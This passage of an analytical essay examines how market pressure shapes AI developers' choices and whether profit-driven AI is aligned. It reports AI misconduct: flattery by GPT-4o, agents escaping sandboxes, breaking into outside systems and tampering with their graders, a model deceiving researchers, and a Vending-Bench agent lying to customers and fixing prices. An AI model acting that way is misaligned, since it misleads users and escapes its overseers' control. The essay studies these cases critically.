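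Evidence on whether markets generally make people less moral is mixed. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a laboratory mouse be killed. About 46 percent of those who decided alone took the money. When people bargained over a mouse's life, more than 70 percent of the sellers accepted €10 or less. But in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir found that the decline in moral behavior came from making the same decision repeatedly, whether or not there was a market.

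Comparisons between societies even suggest the opposite effect. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in fifteen small-scale societies play a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Offers were more generous in societies where people traded more. People who trade regularly may learn to deal fairly with strangers, or fair-minded societies may find it easier to trade.

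Bowles's claim that markets influence values is therefore better supported than the claim that markets corrupt them. Schools, religions and governments influence values too, so nobody can observe preferences that no institution has influenced. But people can still say whether they are glad they acquired a taste. Many smokers are not, and many of Bursztyn's students were not either.

### Goods that a price may not suit

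In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. We use a hammer, respect a colleague, admire a painting and love a child. Market norms suit things that are properly valued by using them. A buyer may do what he likes with his hammer, need not explain why he wants it, and can replace it with another of the same kind. Someone who treated a friend that way would misunderstand friendship, even if he put a high price on it. This objection would hold even if incomes were equal, prices included every harm and nobody regretted a purchase.

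Her argument is therefore about how people use a price as well as how high it is. If a plan would flood a valley for a reservoir, an economist might ask the residents how much money they would accept for the loss, then compare the total with the value of the water. Some residents will refuse to name a sum. Economists have to discard these refusals or treat them as very large numbers, but Anderson thinks they make sense. The residents may regard the valley as something they hold in trust, and want to argue about its future as citizens. A willingness-to-pay survey records how strongly they feel but not their reasons, which are what might persuade other people.

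One reply is that a health service with a fixed budget puts a value on life even if it refuses to set a price. If it pays $30,000 for a treatment that adds a year of healthy life but rejects another that costs $300,000 for the same gain, it has implicitly valued that year somewhere between the two amounts. If it never works out that value, it may spend $300,000 on one patient when the same money would have given ten others a year each. This is a strong argument for counting costs, but it doesn't show that the value should depend on what patients would pay. Many public health services deliberately set it another way, so that a year of life counts the same for poor and rich patients.

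Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski (2015) give a different reply in *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, arguing that the meaning of a payment depends on convention. A gift of money is an insult in some cultures and the usual wedding present in others. Brennan and Jaworski think we should change a convention against paying for something if it does serious harm. For example, if paying kidney donors would save thousands of lives, the feeling that payment is degrading would be a poor reason to let patients die.

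This reply works well against objections that rest only on what a payment expresses, but Anderson's argument also concerns how people behave once market norms apply. In a 1990 article, *Is Women's Labor a Commodity?*, she objected that commercial surrogacy contracts require a woman to suppress her love for the child she is carrying, and a new convention about money would not change that requirement. Her argument doesn't cover everything that is bought and sold, however, because money often coexists with other ways of valuing something. Nurses draw a salary and still care about their patients, and people buy wedding rings without treating their marriages as commodities. Anyone who applies her argument to a particular good therefore has to show that payment would drive out the other ways of valuing it. The Haifa day-care centres are some evidence that this can happen, at least with small favours.

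## What commercial pressure has done to AI developers' choices

AI companies are a useful test of the three views. They compete hard for customers and investors, few laws govern how they train their systems, and they sometimes publish reasons for their decisions. A company has an incentive to present a commercial decision as a principled one, so we have to compare its reasons with what it did and what it gave up by doing so.

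### The chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot answered that it "has potential". OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

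OpenAI trains its models partly by giving their answers scores that combine several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can come to favour flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If user approval makes up 30 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.66. At 50 percent, the flattering answer does, at 0.70 to 0.65. The two tie at 40 percent, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer the training favours.

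OpenAI tested several versions of the update on small groups of users, who preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise people and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. It released HH anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

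Three days after the release, OpenAI began restoring a version from March. Sam Altman, its chief executive, indicated that this version was too sycophantic as well, but OpenAI didn't want to lose its improvements in maths, science and coding. The company also changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when trial users like the model.

The view that competition decides what gets built explains the release well. OpenAI's product managers treated the rate at which people came back as an important measure of success, and the company released a version that raised it despite doubts among staff. The rollback is harder to explain this way, since three days is far too short for a market to drive anyone out. On the rules view, the cause was OpenAI's own incentive system, meaning the weights in the training score and the tests for approving a launch,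 which the company could change quickly. But competition may have led OpenAI to choose those measures. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem, which suggests that one company's launch rules can't be the full explanation.

The episode also casts doubt on the view that demand tracks values. Users approved of individual flattering answers but then objected to the model as a whole. The approval and the complaints may have come from different people, because those who complain in public are not a random sample of users. But someone can also enjoy a compliment without wanting an adviser who compliments everybody, and a rating button under each answer measures only the enjoyment.

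Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The cases don't show how many crises the chatbot caused, since some people might have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. This may be partly because people who are already lonely use chatbots more.

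In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and withdrew GPT-4o. GPT-5 flattered users less and was better at recognising distress, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced more competitive pressure than ever before. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The message and memo are the best evidence in this episode that competition influenced the design, because by then OpenAI knew about the harm to some users.

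OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who liked the model had shaped the personality of two later ones, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But 0.1 percent of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would be 800,000. If the figure covers all users, it also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because most people had no access. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users so attached to the model that they built their own versions.

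These users might be like smokers who wish they could stop, or they might have found something they value on reflection. We can't tell which from their payments or protests. OpenAI now lets customers choose the chatbot's personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". This suits people who know what is good for them, but it also leaves the decision to users who are at risk.

### The promise to pause

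OpenAI regards the release of HH as a mistake, whereas Anthropic deliberately weakened a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people build biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the version of 24 February 2026 dropped this language.

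Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

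Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. A company acting alone also could not meet some of the later requirements, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable state hackers.

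Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, which it had introduced alone and at what it calls reasonable cost. It gave up its unconditional promise only for future safeguards it expected to be much harder to put in place. In some situations, depending on what competitors do, it still promises to delay a model or at least improve its safeguards.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
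| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps its lead |
| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

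None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a company with weak safeguards, which is where competitive pressure is greatest. The promise to match careful competitors also lapses if even one of them is careless. If each of four competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of taking strong precautions, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time.

Anthropic dropped a costly promise that its competitors had not made, which appears to support the view that competition determines what gets built. But keeping the promise had not yet hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. A company that wanted to go ahead for purely commercial reasons could have given the same explanation.

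Williams and Freund consider the collective action problem real and had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had a footnote letting it relax its safeguards in some circumstances if others went ahead without them. Even so, many people understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the company for basically giving up on hard commitments, but he thinks breaking them openly is better than breaking them silently.

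The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A weaker promise that the company keeps may therefore be safer than a strong one that gives it a reason to underestimate its own models. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

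Supporters of the rules view can accept that competition makes it hard for one company to pause alone. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, and Anthropic agrees that outside bodies with authority over all leading developers would probably be the best solution. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation. The original policy did have some influence. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which helped form the basis for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Competition did not prevent companies from adopting a common standard, although most of what they adopted probably required little commercial sacrifice.

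Customer demand has little to do with this case. Anthropic's business customers gain little when the company protects its models from foreign spies, because most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. They therefore had little reason to reward Anthropic for promising this protection or to punish it for dropping the promise.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, and the same month the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments, where models practise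 tasks, for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

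OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra, depending on the planned October date.

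OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Many businesses would not want an agent that ignores the limits on its task, so the decision was at least partly about product quality, as the demand view would predict. The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models earlier in September and could keep selling those.

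Customer pressure is a less convincing explanation for the pauses in training, since the organisations whose systems the agents entered often weren't customers. Liability is more plausible. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those organisations might sue. Reputation may have mattered too. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027, while Anthropic was about to list its shares.

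Regulation probably had a weaker direct effect, because the companies presented the pauses as their own decisions. They may still have hoped that visible restraint would make strict laws less likely.

Conviction is the hardest cause to test, because the best evidence for it would be expensive restraint out of public view, which outsiders rarely see. Comparing OpenAI's responses to two problems helps a little. OpenAI kept a version of GPT-4o that it knew to be sycophantic as the default for more than three months when the model harmed users, but it stopped training when its agents got out of their restricted environments. This difference suggests that legal risk and harm to other companies mattered, but OpenAI may also have learned from the first episode or judged the second danger to be greater.

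In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company loses little by letting evaluators in, even if its competitors refuse, but it could lose customers by slowing down alone. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break competition law, so coordination may depend on governments even if every company wants it.

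Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review of OpenAI's systems had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw that affected its safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

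The pauses lasted days or weeks, and in November the two companies were still in what Bloomberg called a "heated battle" for business customers, which fits the claim by supporters of the competition view that restraint only delays a technology. But OpenAI resumed training under stricter conditions and replaced the shelved model with another, so the delay may also have changed what it built. The pauses are too short and too few to show whether companies would stop for a year if a competitor carried on.

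### Automation or assistance

Commercial pressure may also influence whether companies build AI to replace workers or to help them. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) that companies and researchers put too much effort into automation and too little into technology that creates new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson develop the argument in *Power and Progress* (2023). They want engineers to aim for "machine usefulness", meaning tools that make people more capable. They blame research culture and incentives such as the tax system for the focus on automation.

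In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent and, after a 2017 reform, software and equipment at about 5 percent. Suppose a worker would do a job for $16 and a machine would do it for $18. At tax rates of 25 and 5 percent, the worker costs the employer $20 and the machine $18.90. The employer buys the machine, although it uses more resources than the worker would. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they displace workers without making production much more efficient.

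This is a version of the rules view, since a different tax system or research culture would lead to different machines. On the inevitability argument, machines that replace workers will win under almost any rules, because people slow the machines down. On the demand view, companies buy whatever helps them most, but employers usually buy the workplace software, and the price leaves out much of what workers lose. That uncounted loss is the harm behind Acemoglu's estimate of excess automation.

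When Anthropic classified conversations with its chatbot Claude in early 2025, it found that people worked with the model in 57 percent of them and handed it a task in the other 43 percent. In September 2025 it reported that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface was automation. This partly supports Acemoglu and his co-authors, because companies that build AI into their own software mostly use it to automate tasks. But the figures come from one developer, and a company that automates a task may still keep the employee for other work.

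In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a tool designed to assist customer-support staff. It gave more than 5,000 of them suggested answers, which they could use or ignore. Staff resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. The company therefore had a commercial reason to help its workers, which is evidence against the claim that profit always favours replacing them. But the tool had learned from skilled staff's conversations with customers, and a company could later use the same records to train a system that answers customers without staff.

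Evidence on jobs is mixed too. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to estimate a 13 percent relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in eleven Danish occupations up to 2024. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Denmark has different labour laws and the Danish data end earlier. Neither study can show what AI would look like under a different tax system.

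In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) thinks the important question is who chooses what AI systems maximise. Some employers use software to screen out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. The software may work exactly as intended, and the applicants object to its goal. Kasy argues that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy behind AI also controls its goals.

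He explains the concentration of control partly by the cost of making language models better. Researchers at Google DeepMind estimated in 2022 that a model's prediction error L depends on its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Some of a language model's error would remain even with unlimited resources. Doubling the training text reduces the part of the error that depends on the amount of text by only about 18 percent, and halving that part takes about twelve times as much text. Improvements are therefore very expensive. OpenAI had raised nearly $58 billion by February 2026, far more than any university could spend.

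Kasy doubts that giving people property rights over their data would return control to them. A health insurer could pay volunteers for their medical records and learn to predict a disease from facts that anyone can look up. It could then refuse cover to everyone who seems likely to get the disease, including people who never sold their data. The volunteers' consent cannot prevent this externality.

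Customers have some influence over what AI systems do, even when developers control the inputs. OpenAI controlled everything it needed to run GPT-4o, but it withdrew one version after users complained and later brought the model back because paying subscribers wanted it. People who are affected by a system but aren't its customers, such as the rejected applicants, have much less influence.

Kasy would give the people affected by an AI system a say through jury-like bodies, in which a random sample of them learns about the system and decides on its goals. He also suggests letting people vote or delegate their vote to someone they trust. Either might suit a decision that changes slowly, such as which features of a job applicant an employer may consider. It is harder to see how a jury could oversee a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, or one with users in nearly every country.

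Workers have sometimes won influence over AI by bargaining. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their new contract let writers use AI with the company's consent but prevented the company from requiring it. The studios still decided which software to buy. Most workers who face automation have no union strong enough to win such terms.

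## Whether AI that sets priorities by economic return would be value-aligned

The studios chose their own software, but a company can also use AI to choose what to make. Economic return can guide these choices in three ways. An investor can tell an AI to rank projects by expected profit. A retailer can train an AI on customers' reactions, so it learns what sells. And if companies keep copying the AI systems that earn the most, those systems will spread even if nobody told them to earn money.

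In each case, the people who collect the return are likely to get much of what they want. Everyone else benefits only as far as the return reflects their interests. How well it does so depends on who can pay, which harms have a price, and how well customers can judge what they buy.

### Telling an AI to maximise return

Suppose an investor with $1 billion asks an AI to choose between treatment A, with 1 million patients who pay $2,000 each, and treatment B, with 20 million who pay $20 each. If the AI is told to rank them by revenue, it puts A first unless a public subsidy adds more than $80 to what each patient pays for B. If it is given the same information but told to rank them by the number of patients treated, it puts B first without any subsidy.

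Better forecasts can change whether the AI ranks A or B first. With a $50 top-up, B brings in $1.4 billion. If the AI learns that A has only a 60 percent chance of working while B is sure to work, A's expected revenue falls to $1.2 billion and B ranks first. But better forecasts don't change how much each patient counts in the ranking. Without the top-up, one of A's patients counts as much as 100 of B's, because she pays 100 times as much. With the top-up, she counts as much as about 29.

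More accurate forecasts can even reduce the number of patients treated. Suppose the $50 top-up is in place, both treatments are sure to work, and human analysts choose B by mistake one time in ten. Each $1 billion then treats 2.9 million patients on average. An AI that never makes this mistake always chooses A, so each $1 billion treats 1 million. Greater accuracy helps both patients and investors only when treatments that benefit patients more also earn more. If two drugs for the same patients would sell at the same price, an AI that is better at predicting which one works will help both groups.

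Decision theory enters a machine through U, the utility in Naudé's formula E[U(L)]. A person's U stands for preferences she already has. A machine has no U until engineers give it an objective or reward to maximise, or a loss to minimise. Naudé also gives a version for a machine with limited computing power, which maximises:

(1 − β)·E[U(L)] − β·D(p‖p₀)

Here p₀ gives the probability that the machine would choose each option before any calculation, and p gives the probability afterwards. D is relative entropy, which Blume and Easley used to measure mistaken beliefs, and β is the weight of the penalty on calculation. If cheaper computing lowers β, the machine gets closer to the option with the highest U, but U stays the same, so an AI with a thousand times the computing power would still count one of A's patients as 100 of B's.

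Whether such an AI is aligned depends on whose goals we mean. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Direct alignment fails in one of their examples, where Ted leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applicants, but the program infers it from names and addresses and produces the bias he wanted to avoid. In another, Mark builds a system that keeps people on a social network, and he leaves it running after he finds out that it is increasing political polarisation. His system is directly aligned, because it works as he intended, but it is not socially aligned.

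An AI that funds treatment A is directly aligned with an investor who wants profit. It would not be directly aligned with a charity that wants to treat as many people as possible but whose staff entered revenue as the objective. Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps, any of which can fail: the operator has to work out what she wants, she has to convey it to the system, and the system has to turn it into the right actions. The charity failed at the second step, and carrying out the instruction more skillfully would not correct that.

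Social alignment is harder to define, because people disagree about how to weigh one person's gain against another's. Korinek and Balwit accept that the ideal is unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. It would probably rank treating 20 million people above treating 1 million, if the gain for each person and the research cost were the same. It might not rank a treatment for children against one for their grandparents.

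Korinek and Balwit also compare AI with ordinary employment. Economists usually assume that workers have their own goals, so an employer has to use pay and supervision to get what she wants. AI developers try to choose the AI's goals directly. This could give employers more control, but it also removes a check on them, because workers sometimes object to their employer's actions, as some of OpenAI's staff did over the flattering version of GPT-4o. A program that ranks projects by return won't flag such problems unless someone has designed it to.

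An AI that runs a business has more ways to raise its return than one that ranks projects, and some of them are dishonest. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a vending machine in a year-long simulation, starting with $500. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund that it didn't pay, and falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version where several models competed, it persuaded the others to fix prices.

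These results don't show how the model would run a real shop. The instructions encouraged ruthlessness, the simulation had no courts, and the model may have treated it as a game in which bluffing is acceptable. By contrast, an earlier Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025 let staff talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes at a loss. How hard a model pursues profit evidently depends on its training and instructions, so a company can't assume that an AI manager will behave as ethically as a chatbot made by the same developer.

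### Training an AI on what sells

Opus 4.6 had an explicit instruction to make money. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead tested models that were told to stay truthful while they learned from customers' choices. It used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for American congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

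For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning behind that message. Text feedback, their name for the second method, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested each trained model on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for misleading or false messages.

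| Share of messages judged misleading or false | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback | Relative change with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26% |
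| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −29% |

In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Both models also came to use populist language and encourage unsafe behaviour more often, though not everyone would count populism as a failure of alignment.

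The relative changes make some of these effects look larger than they are. Llama's sales pitches became 14 percent more likely to mislead, which is only about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks Llama's rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training. Qwen's result on social media is much stronger because false posts rose from about 17 to 48 in a thousand and the checks agreed closely. But Llama's false posts fell on the same task, and El and Zou do not explain why.

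The paper's abstract also wrongly pairs figures from two different training methods. It reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. In the detailed results, the sales gain of 6.3 points came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised Llama's misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, while the 14 percent rise came from text feedback.

Such training could increase falsehood without anyone rewarding it on purpose, depending on what buyers can find out. Suppose 2 percent of a model's pitches invent a feature, and buyers who can't check prefer those pitches to honest ones 60 percent of the time. If the model learns to write pitches exactly like the winning ones, the share with invented features rises to 2.4 percent after one round of training and about 11 percent after ten. If buyers can check, and prefer the pitches with invented features only 40 percent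 of the time, the same training lowers the share to about 0.2 percent after ten rounds.

El and Zou tested whether real people responded like the simulated ones. Participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, which is almost exactly what the simulation predicted and very unlikely to be luck. This shows that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but not that falsehoods were the reason, because El and Zou asked participants about buying and not about honesty.

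The simulated buyers also differed from real customers. They read two pitches and chose once, and they could not look up a claim, return a disappointing product or warn their friends. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims. The results also changed when El and Zou replaced the buyers' life stories with profiles listing facts such as age and income. Training still increased misleading sales pitches and populism, but on average election disinformation no longer increased and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

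These limits partly support Barnett's argument that customers will shape what AI systems value, because real customers can do more than simulated ones to discourage lying. But his argument holds only if customers notice the lie. A buyer will eventually find out that a watch case isn't silicone, but someone who reads a false news post or takes flattering advice from a chatbot may never find out.

El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, but the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell or to attract attention.

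### AI systems that spread because they earn

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition might favour harmful AI even if no developer trained a model on sales. Natural selection needs only individuals that differ, pass on their features, and leave more or fewer copies depending on those features. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many variants, base new models on old ones, and drop models that few people use. A company that lets AI act without waiting for human approval may also outpace one that doesn't. Hendrycks expects the systems that spread to include ones that acquire resources, resist replacement, or deceive people when it helps them, even if, as with Alchian's travellers, nobody plans the result.

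Selection could work faster among AI systems than among firms, because AI more easily meets Winter's two conditions, that profitable behaviour persists and that it expands. A company can copy a model exactly, and it can run thousands more copies as soon as it has the computers. But developers often replace their models within months, and a customer who chooses a model because it writes good code also gets the rest of its behaviour. Selection on any single trait, such as honesty, may therefore be weak.

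Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that companies and users select AI for its usefulness to them, not for its ability to survive. Animals had to compete for resources, so evolution gave them a drive to stay alive and dominate their rivals. A language model doesn't look for its own electricity, and it would stop if the power failed. Heylighen concludes that selection makes AI submissive. He worries more about flattery than about AI seeking dominance, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can reinforce a user's delusions or despair.

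This is a good reply to the fear that AI will inherit an animal's desire for power. But a system that is useful to its user is only directly aligned. A program that writes fraudulent emails, for example, is very useful to a fraudster. Systems with no drive to survive can also do harm because of how developers score them. Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that before and during the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

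Lo and Zhao built a model to find out when selection would favour AI that benefits people. They group AI systems into lineages, such as all the copies of one model family. A copy is aligned if it spends a share c of its income on a service to people, and self-directed if it spends everything on making more copies.

Being good for people in general gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals. If it keeps the public healthy and productive, every other lineage gains from that too, without paying for it. An aligned lineage gains an advantage only if people reward it in particular. Let B be the size of the reward as a share of a copy's normal income, and let s be the chance that an aligned copy receives it. A self-directed copy receives it by mistake with probability 1 − s. Selection then favours complete alignment if people can tell the two apart better than by guessing and:

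(2s − 1)·B ≥ c

If the service costs 10 percent of income and people judge correctly 90 percent of the time, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. If they judge correctly only 60 percent of the time, the reward has to be 50 percent, and if they are guessing, no reward is large enough.

Some alignment can survive even without such rewards, because all the copies in a lineage may fail together, for example through a shared security flaw. People then choose which copies to restore. Let p be the chance of such a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and let a be the lineage's ability to restore copies by itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them. The share of aligned copies that gives the fastest long-run growth is:

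p/c − (1 − p)·(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)·a/(2s − 1)

The share is set to zero if the result is negative and to one if it is above one. With p at 2 percent, c at 10 percent, perfect judgement and no ability to self-restore, the share is 20 percent. As with the Kelly rule, the reason is that a lineage that serves nobody grows faster in most cycles but loses everything the first time it fails, like the trader who staked all his money on "yes".

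If people judge correctly 95 percent of the time, the aligned share falls to about 15 percent. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the share falls below 4 percent. With these values of p and c, no alignment lasts once the lineage is about a fifth as good as people at restoring itself, even if people judge perfectly.

Lo and Zhao give several reasons why the conditions for alignment may not last. AI systems could put resources into restoring themselves, and once that takes fewer resources than earning people's help, selection favours only self-restoration. If the number of AI systems grows while people's capacity to help does not, each system gets less help and has less reason to earn it. Judging AI behaviour also takes effort. A company that pays to audit its AI suppliers may improve AI for everybody, including competitors that paid nothing, so too few companies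 will do it. And when inspections are imperfect, harsher penalties can favour systems that only look aligned.

The formulas show which conditions matter but not how likely they are, and the values of p and c in these examples are only illustrations. The model also assumes that self-directed AI harms people, though many such systems might neither help nor harm them. And it leaves out the companies that currently decide which AI systems to train and how many copies to run. A company may keep its AI honest to obey the law or protect its reputation, even when dishonest systems would spread faster. The model will describe the situation better if companies hand those decisions to AI as well.

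### An economy that needs fewer people

Economic return could become a worse guide to human interests even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and that governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, people could no longer pressure employers by striking or governments by withholding taxes. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to keep in another. For example, companies that earned more from AI could spend more on lobbying, and a government funded by taxes on those companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

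*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with states that live on oil revenue, which have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth.

Suppose that wages make up $60 of every $100 of income, and that the poorer half of the population owns no shares or property and earns a third of all wages. That half then has $20 to spend. If AI doubles total income to $200 but wages fall to $24, the poorer half has only $8, and its share of total income falls from 20% to 4%. An AI that ranks products by revenue would then give these people's wants much less weight, although they need food and medicine as much as before, which would put them in the position of treatment B's patients in nearly every market.

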